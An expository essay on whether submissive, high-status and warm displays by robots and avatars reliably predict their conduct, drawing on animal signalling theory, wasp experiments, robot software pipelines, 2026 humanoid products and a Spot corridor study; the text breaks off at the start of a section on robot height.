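# Deference, status and warmth signals in robots and avatars: are they honest?

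## What are deference, status and warmth signals, and what makes one honest?

A four-legged robot is walking down a corridor when a person comes the other way. The robot crouches. The person concludes that it will give way, and walks on without slowing down.

Deference, status and warmth signals are displays of this kind: postures, looks, gestures and tones of voice that people read as submission, rank or goodwill. Humans and many other animals produce them, and engineers now build them into robots and avatars, the animated faces and bodies through which an AI system speaks on a screen or in virtual reality. The person in the corridor saw the robot crouch and drew a conclusion about what it would do in the next few seconds. That conclusion is only as reliable as the link between the crouch and whatever controls the robot afterwards, and a robot can crouch without any such link. Biologists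 and economists have studied a very similar problem for half a century, mostly in birds, wasps and job applicants.

### Signals, cues and dispositions

A display is any visible or audible behaviour that people take as information about the one who shows it. Biologists use the word signal more narrowly. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* gives the definition evolutionary theorists use, which Scott-Phillips adapted from Maynard Smith and Harper. A signal is an act or structure that affects how other organisms behave, evolved because of those effects, and works because the response to it also evolved. Shoving a rival off a branch also changes what the rival does, but theorists call this coercion because it would work on an animal with no evolved response to shoving.

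A cue conveys information but did not evolve for that purpose. *The Indexical Voice* describes cues as information "given off" and signals as information "given". A loud voice, for example, may be a cue to health or strength. Such a cue can evolve into a signal if animals that exaggerate it leave more offspring.

Robots have no evolutionary history, so for machines a signal has to be defined differently, as a display that someone produced because of its effect on those who perceive it. Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Communicative Robot Signals*, also drop the evolutionary requirement. They prefer not to separate signals from cues in robots, because the same people design a robot's looks and movements in the same period and for the same communicative ends. Instead, they distinguish intentional signals from "consequential" ones, which are by-products of something else. In one of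 their cases, a Fetch, a wheeled research robot, turned in a circle to reset its navigation software, and onlookers thought it was confused or being extra careful. The older distinction still describes this case well enough, since the turn was a cue that people misread.

The person in the corridor wants to know about a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as giving way or accepting correction. A robot that halts once because a sensor failed has not shown a disposition to yield. A deference signal is a display that people read as "I yield to you". A status signal is one they read as a claim to high or low rank, authority or expertise, and a warmth signal is one they read as goodwill. These categories overlap, since people can read a crouch as both deference and low rank.

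### Two kinds of rank, and why warmth is something else

Psychologists distinguish two routes to high rank, dominance and prestige. Dominance is rank gained by force or the threat of it. According to *Rebels with a cause?*, people typically respond to dominance by submitting passively out of fear. They tend to dislike dominant individuals and grant them leadership only reluctantly, although economic uncertainty and conflict between groups make people more willing to do so. Prestige is rank that others grant freely because they think someone is good at something. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* credits Cheng, Tracy and Henrich with separating the two empirically, but cautions that the evidence is mostly behavioural and that almost no brain-imaging study isolates freely given deference from rank in general.

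Deference therefore has at least two sources, fear and respect for expertise. An employee keeps quiet in front of a bullying manager, and a junior doctor takes a good surgeon's advice, but the employee will stop deferring once the threat is gone. Robot makers also aim for different impressions. Urakami and Seaborn (2022), in *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction*, describe the K5, a security robot, as sturdy and intimidating, and compare it with small toy-like robots with facial expressions for play.

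Warmth and deference can occur separately. A nurse who smiles kindly while insisting that a patient take a tablet is warm but not deferential, while a cornered animal that crouches is yielding without feeling any goodwill. Someone who expects an avatar to accept correction because it has a gentle voice is inferring deference from warmth, without any evidence of deference.

### Which postures, looks and voices carry these meanings

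The best-described dominance display combines an expanded body, a neutral face and a head tilted down. *Is a downwards head tilt a cross-cultural signal of dominance?* reports that people in different cultures recognise it. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, a review, reports that a downward tilt conveys dominance far more strongly than an upward one, which people associate mainly with pride and prestige. Smiling substantially weakens an impression of dominance. Dominant and prestigious people may also expand their bodies differently. In exploratory analyses of real contests for rank, prestigious people pushed out their chests slightly and stretched their torsos, while dominant people spread their arms and took up space.

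*Nonverbal Behaviors "Speak" Relational Messages of Dominance, Trust, and Composure* lists a collapsed body and an averted gaze as signs of submission. Its vocal signs of dominance include low pitch, loudness, rapid speech and varied tone. Silence can be a threat in one setting and a sign of submission in another.

Apparent size may explain part of this. The four studies in *Larger than Life* found that high-status and low-status postures change how large a person looks, and that postures convey dominance better the more they change apparent size. A crouch fits this pattern, and so does the difference between collapsing the body and lowering only the head while the body stays broad and upright. Lowering only a robot's head to make it look submissive could plausibly make it look dominant instead.

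People in different cultures may read these signals differently. Much of the evidence on head tilt comes from North American samples, and the cross-cultural result concerns dominance specifically, so it would be rash to extend it to nods or eye contact. Urakami and Seaborn write that people in most places read facial expressions of basic emotions similarly, but that many other nonverbal cues are shared only within particular cultures or generations. They mention a comparison in which Japanese and Australian participants differed over how humanlike, alive and intelligent an android seemed.

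### Honesty as a matter of frequencies

A signal is honest if it reliably accompanies the quality or disposition that people take it to show. The word doesn't imply sincerity, since biologists apply it even to feathers. An honest signal can sometimes be wrong, as long as acting on it is better on average than ignoring it.

Holthaus and colleagues use the word differently. They judge honesty by the information the robot has, so a receptionist robot that points the wrong way because of a bad sensor still points honestly. That is a reasonable way to audit a design, but the visitor still ends up in the wrong room, and the statistical sense is the one that matters to somebody deciding whether to keep walking. (Whether an empty display is also a deception in the moral sense is a further question.)

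Some invented numbers make the statistical sense exact. Take 100 robots, of which 50 will yield to a person and 50 will not. Suppose 90% of the yielding robots crouch, and 10% of the others do. Then 45 yielding robots crouch and so do 5 that will not yield, and a person who meets a crouching robot should believe that it will yield with probability

45 / (45 + 5) = 90%.

Staying upright is informative too, because only 5 of the 50 upright robots will yield. Now suppose 90% of both groups crouch. Of the crouching robots, 45 will yield and 45 will not, so seeing a crouch leaves the observer's belief that the robot will yield at its initial 50%. The crouch can be equally graceful in both cases, and only the share of non-yielding robots that crouch has changed.

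In general, seeing the display multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two frequencies, which is 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. The result also depends on the prior odds. If only 10 robots in 100 yield, and 90% of those crouch while 10% of the others do, then 9 yielding robots and 9 others crouch. Even though the signal is fairly honest, a robot that crouches has only a 50% chance of yielding.

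### What keeps the frequencies apart

If nothing prevents it, individuals with and without the quality should come to show the display at similar rates, because an individual without the quality would often gain by showing the display anyway. Feigning weakness can benefit an animal as much as feigning strength. For example, some male bluegill sunfish look and behave like females, which lets them slip into nests that territorial males are guarding.

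Honesty is easiest to explain when nobody gains by lying. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) cites the economists Crawford and Sobel, who showed that "cheap talk", messages with no direct effect on anyone's payoff, can be informative as long as sender and receiver want similar things. Holthaus and colleagues give the example of the greater honeyguide, an East African bird that leads people to the nests of wild bees. Its calls and the height of its flight predict how far away the nest is. The people take the honey and leave some behind, so a bird that led them nowhere would go hungry.

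When interests conflict, a physical constraint can keep a signal honest. Maynard Smith called a signal an index if an animal cannot fake it because of how its body works. Signals of fighting ability sometimes come close to this, when the animal displays the weapon it fights with. In the model in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* (Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw, 2024), honest signals evolved to be larger than dishonest ones, other things being equal, because they served as both display and weapon.

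Researchers were wrong for a long time about the role of cost in honest signalling. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because only a good male could survive the burden of carrying it. He later claimed that all honest signals work this way and called the idea the handicap principle. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) describes how several early attempts to model the argument failed, and how Richard Dawkins objected that on this logic selection should favour males with one leg and one eye. Then in 1990 Alan Grafen published a model in which honest signals were stable, and most of the field accepted his claim that it vindicated Zahavi.

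Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen had misdescribed the model. Its signallers stay honest because each further step of display harms a poor-quality male more than a good one, not because display burdens the honest male.

Suppose an agent gains 10 if others believe it is deferential. A truly deferential agent loses 4 by displaying deference and a pretender loses 15, say because the display includes standing aside for half a minute, which is worse for an agent determined to get through first. Each agent displays if it would gain more than it loses. The deferential agent nets 6, so it displays. The pretender would net −5, so it doesn't. Anyone who sees the display can therefore trust it. The table varies the two losses.

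| Cost to a deferential agent | Cost to a pretender | Net gains from displaying | Who displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 6 and −5 | Only the deferential agent |
| 0 | 15 | 10 and −5 | Only the deferential agent |
| −1 (displaying is pleasant) | 15 | 11 and −5 | Only the deferential agent |
| 15 | 15 | −5 and −5 | Neither |
| 4 | 4 | 6 and 6 | Both |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.9 and 9.9 | Both |

The display separates the two types whenever the benefit of being believed, 10, lies between their two costs. This remains true if the honest agent's cost falls to zero or below. If the display costs both types more than 10, neither displays. If it costs both types 0.1, both display and an observer learns nothing from it. Economists call this outcome pooling, and they call the outcome separating when only the honest type displays. Pooling can be fragile, because agents gain the net 9.9 only while observers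 keep believing the display. If most agents are deferential anyway, believing all of them may still be sensible.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove the general version. In their set-up a signaller of quality q asks for an amount z of something the receiver controls, such as food or a mating. B is the signaller's benefit, and ẑ is the amount that the receiver does best to give. Some further function T has to be added to B so that the signaller also does best at ẑ. They show that T must have the form

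T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

where the primes mark first and second derivatives with respect to z. Add this to B and differentiate at ẑ. The first derivative is B′ − B′ = 0, so ẑ is a flat point. The second is B″ − B″ − 2ε = −2ε, which is negative whenever ε is positive, so ẑ is a peak and the signaller loses by asking for a little more or a little less. D(q) is what an honest signaller pays at equilibrium, and it has dropped out of both conditions. It can be positive, zero or negative. When survival multiplies reproductive success instead of adding to it, the terms do not separate so neatly, but Számadó and colleagues find free and even profitable honest signals there as well. They also mention that peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones, which is awkward for a handicap.

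Számadó, Samu and Takács tested the same idea on people. In Budapest, 196 students played a game in which a sender of high or low quality chose one of two arbitrary symbols, and a receiver then decided whether to give the sender a prize worth 1,200 forints. Receivers did best by giving only to high-quality senders. The experimenters separately varied what high-quality senders paid for the "high" symbol and how much extra each type paid to switch to it from the other symbol. When switching cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints and high-quality senders 200, so that only high-quality senders could gain by switching, 71% of signals were honest. When the two symbols cost the same, 49% were honest, which is chance level. When switching cost both types 1,500 forints, 56% were honest. The price high-quality senders paid for the "high" symbol made no detectable difference. Honesty was 60% when they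 paid 100 forints, 57% when the symbol was free and 59% when they earned 100 forints by using it.

That is good evidence against Zahavi, but only moderate evidence that high- and low-quality senders settle on different signals. Even with the favourable costs, about a third of high-quality senders were still not using the high symbol in the last rounds, and receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time. Partial honesty may be the norm. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated a standard signalling game in which either handicaps or partly honest signalling could evolve, and found that partly honest signalling was far more likely to.

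The handicap principle still has defenders. *Maynard Smith revisited* treats it as established in theory and by an experiment with blue jays, in which honesty persisted when signals were costly and disappeared when their cost was low. That result would favour Zahavi only if the costs that honest birds themselves incurred kept them honest. If high costs simply made lying unprofitable, the result fits the newer account equally well.

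### False badges and who punishes them

Some signals seem to be honest even though they take almost no resources to produce. Biologists call one group of these badges of status. They are patches of colour or pattern that correlate with fighting ability and let rivals settle a dispute without a fight. If a badge is easy to produce, other animals have to impose the penalty for a false one.

Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, tested whether paper wasps punish rivals that signal dishonestly. Queens with more broken-up black facial patterns tend to be dominant. A contest ends when one wasp crouches and lowers her antennae, a clear signal of deference. The experimenters painted some queens' faces to make them look stronger, gave others a hormone substitute that makes them behave more dominantly, did both to a third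 group, and gave a control group sham treatments. Each queen then met an unfamiliar rival for two hours, in a total of 81 trials.

Queens with only the painted face received more aggression than any other group, while queens with both the painted face and matching behaviour received no more than the controls. Self-interest is enough to explain this. A rival who meets a queen with a strong face but weak behaviour benefits from fighting on, because she may win a higher rank than she would by deferring to the face.

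The queens that had weak-looking faces but behaved strongly are the closest parallel to a robot that crouches and then keeps advancing. They did not draw extra attacks, but their contests were more likely to run the full two hours with neither wasp submitting. A false display of weakness left both sides worse off here too.

Tibbetts and Izzo add that in short encounters over something of little value, wasps rely on a rival's facial markings, accurate or not. They test whether the markings are accurate when the contest is long or the stakes are high.

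It is doubtful how general any of this is. The textbook example of a badge of status is the black bib of the male house sparrow. *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* (Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2018) combined published and unpublished data and found only a small average link between bib size and rank, with an interval that included zero. The unpublished studies alone showed essentially no link. The paper also notes that other researchers have repeatedly challenged the paper wasp's badge. In 2024 a broader meta-analysis linked colour to aggression across animals and favoured badges as the explanation. *Fifty Years Later, and We Still Don't Know About Badges of Status* (Sánchez-Tójar and D'Amelio, 2026) re-analysed it and still found an average correlation of about 0.2, but results varied so widely that a new study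 could plausibly find a strong link in either direction. Sánchez-Tójar and D'Amelio also checked 11 of the 74 underlying studies against the originals and found problems in 8. Punishment is a coherent explanation for how a signal that is easy to produce stays honest, and one careful experiment supports it, but nobody has shown that animals generally keep signals honest this way.

### Why a programmed posture is different

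Tibbetts and Izzo report that in the wasps, the hormone that goes with dominant behaviour also goes with a stronger-looking face. The experimenters had to use paint to break the connection. A robot's programmed posture is more like the painted face, because an engineer can pair the same crouch command with a route planner that always yields or one that never does. The crouch is therefore not an index, though it would be if it physically cut power to the legs. It also drains the battery by the same amount in both robots, which is the case in the bottom row of the table. When a robot crouches and then barges past, a pedestrian's shouting punishes it only if somebody has arranged for complaints to change the software. Shared interest helps a little, since neither the pedestrian nor the robot's operator wants a collision, but the operator also wants the parcel delivered on time.

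People formed their responses to deference, status and warmth signals among humans and animals, in which a single nervous system produces both the posture and the next move. A robot benefits from those responses from the first meeting.

The company that made the robot could still guarantee the signal, because a company can lose something. Suppose the crouch costs the maker 0.1 whether or not the robot yields, being believed is worth 10, and a maker caught selling robots that crouch but don't yield loses 100 in sales, damages or fines. Faking then has an expected cost of 0.1 plus 100 times the chance of exposure, so it is unprofitable once that chance passes 9.9%. An honest maker pays only the 0.1, provided that nobody accuses it wrongly. The same arrangement, a penalty that falls on cheats, worked in the Budapest laboratory, but here it falls on a firm. Law can raise the 100, and repeated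 dealings raise the chance of exposure, since a hospital that runs twenty of these robots will see thousands of crouches and quickly learn whether the robots yield afterward.

A pedestrian sees a robot crouch once, in a short encounter with little apparently at stake. Wasps trust another wasp's face in the same conditions. Someone else, such as a fleet buyer, insurer or regulator, therefore has to test whether the robot yields when it crouches, and the results have to reach the public with the maker's name attached. If pedestrians cannot tell one company's robots from another's, a firm whose robots crouch without yielding makes them doubt every robot's crouch, and that firm bears only part of the resulting loss of trust.

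## How do robots and avatars produce these displays?

In many current robots and avatars, the software that triggers a crouch or a smile is almost unconnected to the software that decides what happens next. Engineers tend to build such systems in layers. Fu's (2025) textbook, *Foundation of Affective Computing & Interaction*, lists a perception layer of sensors, a decision-making layer, and a feedback layer that includes emotional expression.

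### From microphone to motor

Reachy Mini is a small desk robot with a movable head and two antennas. Its conversation program is open source, and Schaeff's *Build a Talking Robot with Gemini Live and Reachy Mini* traces one exchange through it from start to finish.

The program streams sound from the microphone to a language model that works directly with audio, by default a version of Google's Gemini. The model streams back speech and, in the same stream, can send tool calls, which are short commands that name a function for the program to run. One function plays a recorded emotion clip such as "happy" or "sad", another tilts the head, and a third does nothing, for when no movement is needed. These functions run in the background, so the robot can talk and move at the same time.

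A movement manager then calculates the robot's pose sixty times a second. It plays one main movement at a time from a queue and adds to it a small sway in time with the speech and a small correction that keeps the head turned towards a face. Each movement has its own trigger, and when the queue is empty, the robot moves gently up and down as if breathing.

| Movement | What sets it off | What a viewer could safely infer |
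|---|---|---|
| Emotion clip | A tool call from the language model | The model picked that clip |
| Head sway during speech | The sound of the robot's own voice | The robot is talking |
| Turning towards a person | The position of a face in the camera image | The camera has found a face |
| "Breathing" | An empty movement queue | The robot has nothing else to do |

The breathing is probably the most honest of the four displays, although few owners would guess what it reliably shows. The program also prompts the model to dance, show an emotion, look around or do nothing if nobody speaks for about fifteen seconds, so a curious tilt of the head may mean only that the room has been quiet.

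When a function finishes, the program returns the result to the model, so the robot's speech can refer to something it has just done, such as a dance. But this doesn't tie the robot's manner to what it will do next.

The robot's character comes from a plain text file of instructions. The ready-made characters include a Victorian butler and one that apologises for everything. A second text file lists the functions that the character may use. The instructions affect the robot's actions a little, because the model follows them when it chooses which functions to call. But an owner can give the butler and the apologiser the same permissions, or give the apologiser more.

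### Recorded, tracked and learned movement

The emotion clips are hand-scripted displays, the oldest technique and still a common one. An owner can make new ones with an app called Marionette, which records the robot's head as the owner moves it by hand. Geerling tried this in *Testing Reachy Mini* and found the playback a bit off. Researchers have used similar methods for years. *End-User Puppeteering of Expressive Movements* (2022) describes an earlier system, PAPERINO, in which an experimenter moved a puppet, and a robot in front of the participant copied its movements exactly. A recorded clip is the same every time, so a sad droop looks equally sad whatever the robot is about to do.

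Gaze usually has its own controller. Reachy Mini's finds a face and keeps the head pointed at it, which covers only part of what people do with their eyes. *Interactive Communication* (Daeglau, Getzmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how speakers use gaze to signal that they are finishing a turn, and how an audience's eye contact and nods show a lecturer that it is following. (It uses "avatar" only for a character that a human controls and "agent" for a computer-controlled one, so the terms differ between fields.) A face tracker makes a robot look like an attentive listener without measuring attention. Reachy Mini's head would probably keep following its owner even if the connection to the language model dropped.

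Emo, a robot head from Columbia University, anticipates a person's facial expressions and mirrors them, including smiles, according to Columbia Engineering's *A robot named ‘Emo’ can out-smile you by 840 milliseconds*. The timing makes the smile look shared, and people would ordinarily read it as goodwill. But Emo bases its smile on a prediction of the other person's expression, so the smile is mainly evidence that the other person is about to smile.

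To produce movement that accompanies speech, engineers increasingly train a network instead of writing rules. Another Columbia robot has soft silicone lips that can move in ten independent ways (ten degrees of freedom). UMH's *A nearly human robot* explains that earlier methods of matching lips to sound relied on manual controls, while this group used self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the data and not from human labels. Engineers can generate hand and head gestures in a similar way, by training a network on recordings of people talking until it can predict the movement from the sound. The result often looks more natural than a clip, but it reveals no more about the robot's plans, because the network's input is speech and a sentence that sounds apologetic will produce apologetic gestures.

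### Avatars and the filter in front of the face

An avatar uses an animation program instead of motors, and the designer has to decide how the program gets its cues. One method is to have the language model label its own replies. Hugging Face's *Reachy Persona Experience*, a community program for the same desk robot, has the model tag each reply with the emotion it should convey, then maps the tag to a robot expression and an emotional tone of voice.

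*Can Virtual Agents Care?* (Truong, Mach and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller pipeline for an avatar that talks to students about stress, sleep and relationships. Software first turns the student's speech into text. The system then looks up relevant passages in health guidelines and research papers, searching the web if it finds too little, and adds the last five turns of conversation and the three most similar past exchanges. A language model uses all this to write a reply. A second model checks whether the reply encourages self-harm or violence, contains hateful language or gives unethical advice. Only replies it labels safe go to the renderer, which produces the voice, facial expressions and gestures.

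A text filter makes the avatar's most important decision about conduct, whether to give a reply at all, before the face moves. If the filter blocks a reply, the renderer produces no face for it. Otherwise, the renderer performs whatever it receives. Because the filter checks the text before the voice is generated, it cannot detect a tone that is much more reassuring than the advice justifies.

### Where a moving robot's conduct comes from

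In a robot that shares a corridor with people, a task planner selects the next errand, and a control policy, the program that turns a goal into movements, works out the steps. Limits on speed and distance override both when somebody gets too close, and the operator may add business rules, such as a delivery deadline. An engineer could program the robot to crouch whenever a person comes within three metres. The crouch would then use the same sensor as the speed limit, but it would not depend on the planner's decision about who goes first.

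Disney has built a robot in which display and movement are harder to separate. *Autonomous Human-Robot Interaction via Operator Imitation* (Christen, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-legged robot, 66 centimetres tall, that a skilled operator steers with a hand-held controller. The researchers recorded 37 minutes of the operator controlling the robot in a default mode and in four moods (happy, sad, angry and shy) while a person walked around it. They then trained a model to predict the operator's commands from the person's position relative to the robot and from the preceding commands. An animation engine blends the predicted commands with prepared animation and sends the result to a control policy, which drives the motors.

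Christen and colleagues chose to imitate the operator's commands rather than the motor movements, partly because the existing motion control already contained the robot's safety constraints. The same constraints apply whatever mood the robot displays, so a bystander can't learn anything about them from whether it acts shy or happy.

Above that level, though, a single model controls both where the robot looks and where it walks. This is closer to the wasps, whose hormones are linked to both the face and the behaviour, than to a crouch an engineer adds to a finished robot. Whether the robot's look predicts its conduct then depends on what the operator did during the recordings. In shy mode the robot approaches carefully, sometimes stops, looks mostly at the ground and avoids eye contact. In default mode it retreats if a person walks towards it, and in angry mode it walks away. The description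 of shy mode doesn't mention retreating, so the angry robot might be more likely to clear the way for a person.

People read the moods fairly well. Twenty of the researchers' colleagues who were not involved in the project spent a minute with each mood and picked its name from the four. They were right 68% of the time for shy and 74% for each of the others, where guessing would give 25%. They mistook the sad robot for a shy one in 21% of cases, because it too looked at the ground. In a separate test of the default mode, they could barely tell whether the model or the operator was in control (54% and 55% correct, against 50% for guessing). The researchers had set the moods by hand, so the shyness that participants recognised did not depend on anything that had happened to the robot.

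### When words and tone come from one network

If a system writes text first and voices it afterwards, an engineer can change the delivery without changing the words. This separates display from conduct. For example, the designer of a bank's avatar could make every loan refusal sound gentler while the bank still refused the same loans.

In Reachy Mini's program, by contrast, one Gemini model produces the words, tone and tool calls in the same session. The tone can therefore depend on the computation behind the reply or action, so the model might sound unsure when it is uncertain of an answer. In a text-first system, uncertainty can affect the voice only if it reaches the speech software through the text, a tag or some other setting. Models like Gemini learn from recordings in which people's tone partly matches their intentions, so they may learn some of that connection.

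Nothing guarantees that it does. Schaeff shows how an owner sets the style, by choosing one of eight ready-made voices and describing a character in writing. The owner could write "speak softly and hesitate before disagreeing" and, two lines later, "always recommend the extended warranty". The model would try to follow both. Developers also train these models to sound natural and pleasant, which favours a warm voice regardless of what the model is about to do. (Whether the network contains anything like an emotion for the tone to express is a separate matter.)

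A combined model also makes the display harder to audit. An engineer can look up the tag to find out why a tagged avatar smiled, but a combined model may leave only the audio to examine. Rules outside the network, such as the permissions file, the speed limits and the operator's business rules, also still determine much of the robot's conduct. Combining words and tone makes an honest voice possible in a way that a separate speech module does not, but someone would still have to measure whether the voice predicts anything about the robot.

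### What designers borrow from the stage

Robot designers learned much of their craft from people who make lifeless things look alive. *Invisible Strings* (Lewis, Collins and colleagues, 2026) traces what they borrowed. Theatre has helped roboticists stage believable encounters, though it offers less guidance on particular movements. They also adopted Laban movement analysis from dance. It describes a movement by its direction, weight, speed and flow, so a designer who wants a timid robot can specify light, slow, indirect gestures.

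Robot designers also drew on Disney's twelve principles of animation. One of them, secondary action, holds that small background movements make a main action more believable, and Reachy Mini's sway during speech derives directly from it. Others suit drawings better than machines, since a robot with a rigid shell can't squash and stretch the way a cartoon character does when it lands.

Lewis and colleagues argue that puppetry fits robots better, because puppets are physical objects that have to obey gravity and often don't look human. They drew thirteen principles from five books and from discussions with a puppeteer on the team, and three professional puppeteers then reduced these to eight. The first is that a living puppet breathes. A slight, regular rise and fall is enough, and quick, shaky breaths make the puppet look anxious. Schaeff says the desk robot moves when idle for the same reason,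 "so it always looks alive".

Another principle is that spectators assume a puppet has emotions and read them into every movement and pause, so a puppeteer can suggest a great deal with very little. This is harmless in a theatre, where everyone knows there is a puppeteer. People in a hospital corridor read emotions into a robot in the same way, but they have not agreed to watch a show, and they may step in front of the robot because of what they imagined.

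The same techniques could also produce informative displays. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a robot might "breathe in" just before it picks up a box, so that a human partner can get ready. They know of no earlier research on breath as this kind of coordination cue. If the lifting command triggered the breath, the breath would reliably precede the lift, which would make it far more useful to the partner than idle breathing, though just as theatrical.

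### What companies were selling in 2026

In September 2026, Vătu's *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* reported on the Yansyn-X2, a humanoid that can cry during an emotional conversation. According to PCWPlus' *Túlléptünk egy újabb határt*, a Hungarian report on the same robot, software analyses the tone and content of the conversation and moves a silicone face to match, and tiny channels then release a drop of liquid at the corner of the eye. When the Chinese maker, Yanxi Technology, showed the robot at a conference in Shanghai, someone asked whether it could cry. A few seconds later its face turned sad and a single tear appeared.

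Most people find it hard to cry on request, which is part of why tears are persuasive. This difficulty makes human tears fairly close to an index, as the last section used the term. The Yansyn-X2 can produce a tear as easily as any other movement, and the demonstration mainly showed that the robot does what people ask.

The robot can't walk yet, but it can turn its head, follow people with its gaze and gesture with its arms. Inspenet describes Xuan, a humanoid from another Chinese company, AheadForm, as a full-body figure with an elaborately expressive face that neither walks nor handles objects. Machines like these can hardly push past people, so their conduct consists of what they say, what they recommend and how they use what people tell them. A bystander can't check any of that by watching.

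UBTECH, a larger Chinese manufacturer, sells its U1 humanoids as companions. It reported more than 13,000 orders in its launch announcement, at prices starting from 119,800 yuan (UBTECH, 2026). The company claims that the robot's language model recognises over twenty emotional states with more than 90% accuracy, and that its lip movements stay within 20 milliseconds of its speech. It also describes a fast system that responds "intuitively" in half a second and a slower one for reasoning, but doesn't say in the announcement which one controls the face. If the fast system does, the robot could look sympathetic before the slower one had worked out what to do about the user's problem.

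These measure how well the robot reads people and how convincingly it moves. A robot could score perfectly on all of them and still give bad advice. The same is true of An'an, a robot panda from Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University. The university's *‘Cyber panda’ to offer emotional support* (2026) says An'an uses vocal tones and facial expressions to understand a person's state of mind, and credits it with "active understanding".

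Some marketing promises the disposition itself as well as the display. AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes the promise that a robot "will never betray you, will always be loyal to you". That loyalty would have to come from the rules about where the robot sends its recordings, whose products it recommends and what happens when the owner's interests conflict with the maker's, not from a better face.

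### "You decide", twice

Suppose a hotel puts an avatar on its reception desk. A guest asks whether to take the cheap room rate or the flexible one, which costs 30 euros more. The hotel has set its booking software to book the flexible rate if the guest names no rate within twenty seconds. The avatar's language model writes a two-word reply, and the hotel can choose between two styles for delivering it.

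| Stage | Deferential style | Commanding style |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | "You decide" | "You decide" |
| Style tag | Deferential | Commanding |
| Posture | Shoulders drop, body shrinks a little | Body upright and broad, face neutral |
| Gaze | Falls to the desk | Stays on the guest |
| Voice | Quiet and slow, with a pause after "you" | Low, loud and quick |
| Booking software | Books the flexible rate after 20 seconds | Books the flexible rate after 20 seconds |

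The first avatar seems to leave the decision to the guest, while the second seems to demand an answer. The booking software doesn't receive the tag or the tone, and its timer starts in both cases. The deferential version may even earn the hotel more money, because a guest who feels no pressure is more likely to stand thinking until the twenty seconds are up.

If the hotel used a single audio model and put the sales target in its instructions, the voice might sound slightly eager, and an alert guest might notice. The hotel could then add an instruction to sound relaxed. Either way, the transcript would show "You decide", so a manager investigating a complaint would need the audio, the style tag or the timer setting to find out what had happened.

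## Do people treat a robot differently when it looks submissive or high in rank?

Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) in Delft staged a corridor encounter with a real robot. In *Safe Spot*, they programmed Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to walk in either a dominant or a submissive style. The submissive style changed how safe people felt around the robot but had no detectable effect on how they moved.

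### A crouching robot in a corridor

The researchers designed the two styles by acting them out in an imaginary hospital corridor, with one researcher playing the robot. In the dominant style, Spot trots with its legs extended and its arm raised. In the submissive style, it crawls with its legs bent and its arm pulled in. Both styles have the same maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second (a slow walk) and the same "obstacle padding" of 0.5 metres, the margin the robot is set to keep around obstacles.

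Twenty-one volunteers each did 32 walks. In half of the walks they met Spot head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide, and in the other half they crossed its path. The robot used each style equally often, in random order. The volunteers used eight five-point scales to rate how safe they had felt, and the researchers averaged the eight ratings.

The crouching robot scored 3.5 and the tall one 3.2. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Crossing the robot's path instead of meeting it head-on also raised the score from 3.2 to 3.5. Eleven of the 21 volunteers had a worse impression of the tall robot, calling it intimidating, scary or arrogant. Some disliked the way it looked at them, because they took the hand at the end of its arm for a face.

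People moved in much the same way around both. In the head-on walks, they passed the tall robot less than a centimetre farther away on average, assuming that the published figures are in metres. Those figures imply a 95% interval from about one centimetre closer to three centimetres farther, which rules out a large effect in this setting, although the narrow corridor left people little room to keep farther away. The timing result is less conclusive. People took about 0.2 seconds longer to reach the closest point with the tall robot, with an interval from roughly zero to almost half a second. In the crossing walks, people got to the crossing point first 81.5% of the time, with no detectable link to the robot's posture. But the robot went first in only about 62 of the 336 walks, so a sizeable difference could have gone undetected.

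In the head-on walks, people usually stepped around Spot, whichever style it was using, and they strayed more from a straight line than it did. Each volunteer met the crouching robot head-on eight times, and on average they still rated it as safer.

The higher safety ratings for the crouching robot may have been justified. Spot's real danger depends on things like its speed, its weight and how early it stops, and the researchers did not measure it. The crouch corrected an exaggerated fear if the tall posture had made people more nervous than a slow robot warranted, but it made them overconfident if they had judged the tall robot correctly. They may also have noticed a real difference, because a robot can move at different speeds in two gaits with the same speed limit. One volunteer found the crouching robot slower and more cautious, and assumed that it would detect people in time. In any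 case, a manufacturer could apparently make people feel safer without changing the speed limit or the padding, so ratings like these are poor evidence that a robot has become safer.

One volunteer read the crouch the opposite way, as "the posture of an animal in stalking", and felt it might pounce. The same person did not expect the robot to move for them, and this prediction was fairly accurate.

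One person in 21 is about 5%, but with a sample of this size, the true share of people who react like that could be anywhere from 0.1% to 24%, even if the volunteers had been randomly selected from the public. But they were mostly young, male and highly educated, all already knew of Spot, and 14 felt positive about it. With 32 walks per person, the comparison of the two styles is fairly precise for these 21 people, but we can't predict from it how a frightened hospital patient with a walking frame would react. The two styles also differed in gait, height and arm position, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the three reassured people.

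### The short table that got more answers

A robot that looks harmless might also be easy to refuse. In *The height leadership advantage in men and women*, Blaker, Rompa and colleagues varied a person's apparent height and found that taller people seemed more leader-like. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) tested whether height gives the same advantage to a robot that looks nothing like a person, and found the reverse.

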